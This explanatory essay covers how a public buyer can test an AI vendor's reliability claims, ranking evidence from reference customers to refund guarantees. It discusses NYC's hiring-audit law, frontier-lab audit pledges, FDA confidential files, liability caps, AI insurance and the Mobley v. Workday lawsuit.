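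Sanford Grossman applied similar reasoning to warranties in 1981. The maker of a reliable product can cheaply promise to pay for failures. Once it does, buyers become suspicious of makers who won't, so the next-best maker has a reason to offer a warranty too, and so on until only the worst offer none. If this worked perfectly for AI, every decent vendor would already guarantee an error rate. It can break down if buyers don't notice failures, if they and the vendor disagree about what counts as a failure, if buyers can cause failures themselves, or if the vendor couldn't afford to pay.

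### Vendor evidence from weakest to strongest

A sceptical buyer can therefore ask whether a vendor with a bad product could give the same evidence without serious loss. The table ranks eight common offers by that test, starting with the weakest.

| What the vendor offers | What it can show | How a vendor with a bad product could still offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference customers | Some buyers are content | Choose the happiest ones |
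| A certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a process for managing AI | Document the process well, whatever the error rate |
| The model's system card | How the developer tested the underlying model | Pass on the developer's document |
| Benchmark scores | The model can do the benchmark's tasks | Report the most flattering benchmark |
| An outside audit | Whatever the auditor examined, on that date | Choose the auditor, the question and the data |
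| A blind test on the buyer's past cases | Error rates on those cases | Use a costlier model or hidden staff during the test |
| Shadow deployment | Error rates on current cases in the buyer's own systems | Give the trial extra attention, then withdraw it |
| Payment when errors exceed a stated rate | The vendor has money at stake | Define errors narrowly, or be unable to pay |

Reference customers can report that their queues are shorter, but they rarely know how many eligible people the tool turned away. Federal agencies that enforce hiring law do not accept testimonials as proof that a test is valid. A customer that has had experts decide a sample of its denied cases again would be a much better reference.

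ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An outside body checks the organisation and issues the certificate. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could sell an assistant that wrongly denies one eligible household in ten. The certificate can help a buyer rule out vendors that do not know who approves their changes. The buyer should also check the certificate's scope, which may exclude the product on offer.

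A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. If ten vendors build rent-aid assistants on the same model, all ten can hand over the same card and benchmark scores. The county can use those documents to compare models, but not to tell careful vendors from careless ones.

In a blind test, the county gives the vendor the applications but keeps the correct answers. A bad vendor can't pass through persuasion if the test has enough cases and allows only one attempt, but it might cheat by having people do some of the work. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors his AI was making purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them. The county can make such cheating harder by running the test on its own account, with a short time limit for each file, and by checking that the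 assistant does as well after launch.

Shadow deployment is harder to fake because it lasts longer and uses live cases, though the vendor's engineers might still watch the trial closely and correct faults by hand. The trial is a better signal if the vendor gets paid for it only when the assistant passes, since a vendor that expects to fail would then be doing months of work for nothing.

The last kind of evidence is a refund guarantee, which draws directly on what the vendor knows. Suppose the vendor charges $500,000 a year and says that its assistant wrongly denies at most 2% of eligible households. Each year, independent experts re-decide a random selection of applications until they have found 1,000 from eligible households. If the assistant denied more than 30 of them, the vendor refunds $200,000.

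An assistant whose true rate of wrong denials is 2% has about one chance in 80 of breaking this limit, so the promise costs its vendor about $2,500 a year on average. An assistant that wrongly denies 5%, as the county's staff do, will almost certainly break it, which would cost its vendor nearly $200,000. Few vendors would knowingly make that promise for the second assistant. But to check the rate, the experts would have to decide about 1,670 applications, which would take about 830 hours at half an hour each.

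If the contract counted only denials that households overturned on appeal, and one wrongly denied household in ten appealed successfully, a 5% error rate would look like 0.5%. A nearly bankrupt vendor could also promise a refund it can't pay, so the county can hold back $200,000 of the fee until the experts have finished.

### What happened when New York City required audits

Audits come in the middle of the ranking because their value depends heavily on who runs them and what they examine. New York City's Local Law 144 gave researchers an early chance to study compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get these tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

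Under New York City's Local Law 144, the auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them high scores, and compare the rates. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the people the tool picks do the job well. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action based on the results, though anti-discrimination laws still apply.

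For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. *Null Compliance* couldn't establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using the same tool, therefore, only one might need an audit.

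Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Publishing a bad audit might give plaintiffs evidence for such a lawsuit. Silence should look suspicious by Grossman's reasoning, but here an employer could be silent because it used no such tool.

The audits that employers and vendors did publish often revealed little about the employer's own hiring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits in 44 reports. Auditors may pool data from many employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Some reports from different employers seemed to contain the same results. About one report in six used test data instead of records from real hiring, and in at least one case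 the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

A more common problem was missing data on applicants' sex or race, which affected 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, which makes the women's rate 90% of the men's. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true figure would be 60%. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Still, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even in audits that lacked this information for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor said that a tool had failed.

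The city rarely caught problems. The state comptroller reviewed its enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The city has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

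Some of the weakness is in the rules themselves, though better enforcement would help. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But it has no list of approved auditors, and it lets a vendor commission the audit of its own product, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year a reason to be lenient.

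An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A group of counties could copy this by choosing the auditor themselves and charging every vendor the same fee.

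### Audits of the companies that build the models

Several proposals would have auditors examine the developers of the most advanced models. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for independent checks on these companies' safety and security practices and proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors would have limited access, as outside testers often do now. The highest level would provide enough assurance to support an international treaty. From labels like these, a reader could at least learn how closely the auditor had looked, which is often unclear from New York's audits.

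The White House has since obtained a promise of outside audits, though with few details. On 29 September, six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

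On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work.

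The accord's audits cover controls on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems, not a buyer's use of a model. A developer could pass every check while its model misread one payslip in 20, so a vendor can't credibly offer the accord as proof that its assistant is reliable. The auditor would also report to the developer's board, so customers might never see the findings. The audits could still help a buyer indirectly, since a developer that monitors its models closely may notice some other faults sooner.

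### Showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence

Developers sometimes have a fair reason for keeping evidence private. Details of a model's training data and known failures could help competitors, and a developer can't easily keep those details secret after sharing them with thousands of customers. The FDA's proposed Foundation Model Device Master File is meant to address this problem in medicine.

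A developer would file the details of its model with the FDA once, and device makers could then cite them, with the developer's permission, without seeing them. According to Applied Clinical Trials, filing would be voluntary and wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

The main objection, which the FDA recognises, is that developers have little reason to file. Suppliers of drug ingredients already use similar confidential files, because drug makers need the information to get their products approved and will buy elsewhere if they can't get it. But a developer of general-purpose models may earn only a small part of its revenue from medical devices. Filing would also create a record of known failures that might matter in a later lawsuit.

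The FDA could strengthen the incentive by requiring more testing of devices whose model has no file. Device makers would then prefer models with a file, and suppliers that stayed silent would lose sales, as Grossman described. But this would also burden small device makers, which have little influence over their suppliers. The county couldn't use the system, because no regulator holds such files for rent-aid software. Even if one did, a file about the model wouldn't show how well the vendor had built the assistant.

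### Who pays for mistakes now

Most vendors limit what they will pay if their product fails. In 2025, Stanford Law School's CodeX centre published figures from the contract-data firm TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped their customers'. A common limit is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms used that limit, with some exceptions, and did not promise that outputs would be accurate.

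Suppose the assistant wrongly denies 600 households and the county must pay each $3,000 in compensation. The county would owe $1.8 million but could recover at most $500,000 from the vendor, and perhaps nothing if the contract also excluded indirect losses. If nobody discovers the mistakes, the households bear the whole loss.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but some insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes. A county should therefore check both its own policy and the vendor's. An exclusion is weak evidence against a particular product, since insurers may lack the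 data to set a price.

Other insurers have started selling cover for AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. As an example of such a failure, the *Financial Times* described a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines insurance with a standard and audits for AI agents.

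An insurer that has tested a product and will lose money if it fails is a more credible judge than an auditor who gets paid either way. But the buyer has to check what the policy covers, who receives the money, and whether all the vendor's customers share one limit. Cover against a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the accuracy was good enough to begin with. An assistant that had always wrongly denied 10% of eligible households might never trigger a payment. If 100 counties shared $5 million of cover and a faulty update hit all of them, each would get $50,000.

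### Mobley v. Workday

A contract that limits what a vendor owes its customers generally can't limit the claims of people who never signed it. Derek Mobley is testing the extent of such claims in a lawsuit he filed against the software company Workday in 2023. He says companies using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability.

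Employment law mostly applies to employers, and Workday didn't employ Mobley or consider doing so. But the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited people for employers.

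The case has grown since then. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants join together in an age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she ruled that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law, even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software penalised signs of illness, such as gaps in employment.

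No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, and the company denies that they did. On 10 November it asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and not to allow wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined that group. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

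That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejected applications will mostly report rejections from every kind of employer. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including those who got interviews. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger, and it shows why a buyer needs a record of what the tool did in each case. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

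If Mobley wins, vendors will have a stronger reason to test for discrimination, though not necessarily for accuracy. The agent theory also gives vendors a reason to insist that customers make the decisions. A county should be wary if a vendor's sales staff promise that the assistant will clear the queue by itself while the contract describes it as advisory.

### Vendors' reasons for refusing to guarantee accuracy

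The refund clause above allows the assistant to wrongly deny up to 30 of 1,000 eligible households, so it doesn't require perfection. Vendors often argue, correctly, that AI is probabilistic and that no software is free of errors, but businesses routinely guarantee things that sometimes fail.

Vendors have a better argument when they say that customers cause many of the errors. An official who uploads last year's income limits could cause hundreds of wrong denials that aren't the vendor's fault. A vendor can reasonably limit the guarantee to settings it has approved and to the kinds of application named in the contract. But it shouldn't be able to exclude every badly photographed lease, because reading such documents is part of what the county is paying for.

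Reliability is hard to guarantee when people disagree about the right answer. For example, a vendor can't sensibly guarantee that 98% of a chatbot's career advice will be good. But rent aid has written eligibility rules, so the county and the vendor can name independent experts in the contract and accept their decisions. If the experts often disagree, the county should probably clarify its rules before automating anything.

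Vendors also say they can't answer for a model that another company may change, but a vendor is better placed than the county to carry this risk because it can choose the developer, negotiate for notice of updates and test a new version before switching. If the developer withdrew a model suddenly, the vendor could fairly ask to suspend the guarantee for a few weeks, provided staff took over the denials in the meantime.

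The most serious objection is that failures can hit every customer at once. Suppose the vendor has 100 customers and promises each the same $200,000 refund. If the customers' results were independent, the vendor would expect to refund one or two of them a year. If a fault in the shared model pushed all 100 over the limit, the vendor would owe $20 million and might go bankrupt, and the counties would have neither a refund nor an assistant. This is a good reason to refuse unlimited liability, but a smaller guarantee would still be informative. With a $50,000 refund, the vendor of the 2% assistant would expect to pay about $600 a year, while the vendor of the 5% assistant would expect to pay nearly the full $50,000.

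A vendor may also say that a guarantee would raise the price. The county can check by asking for two quotes, one with the $200,000 refund clause and one without. A vendor confident in its 2% figure should charge a few thousand dollars more for the clause, plus something for the risk of a shared fault. If it charges $150,000 more, it is pricing the clause as if it had about a 75% chance of paying the refund.
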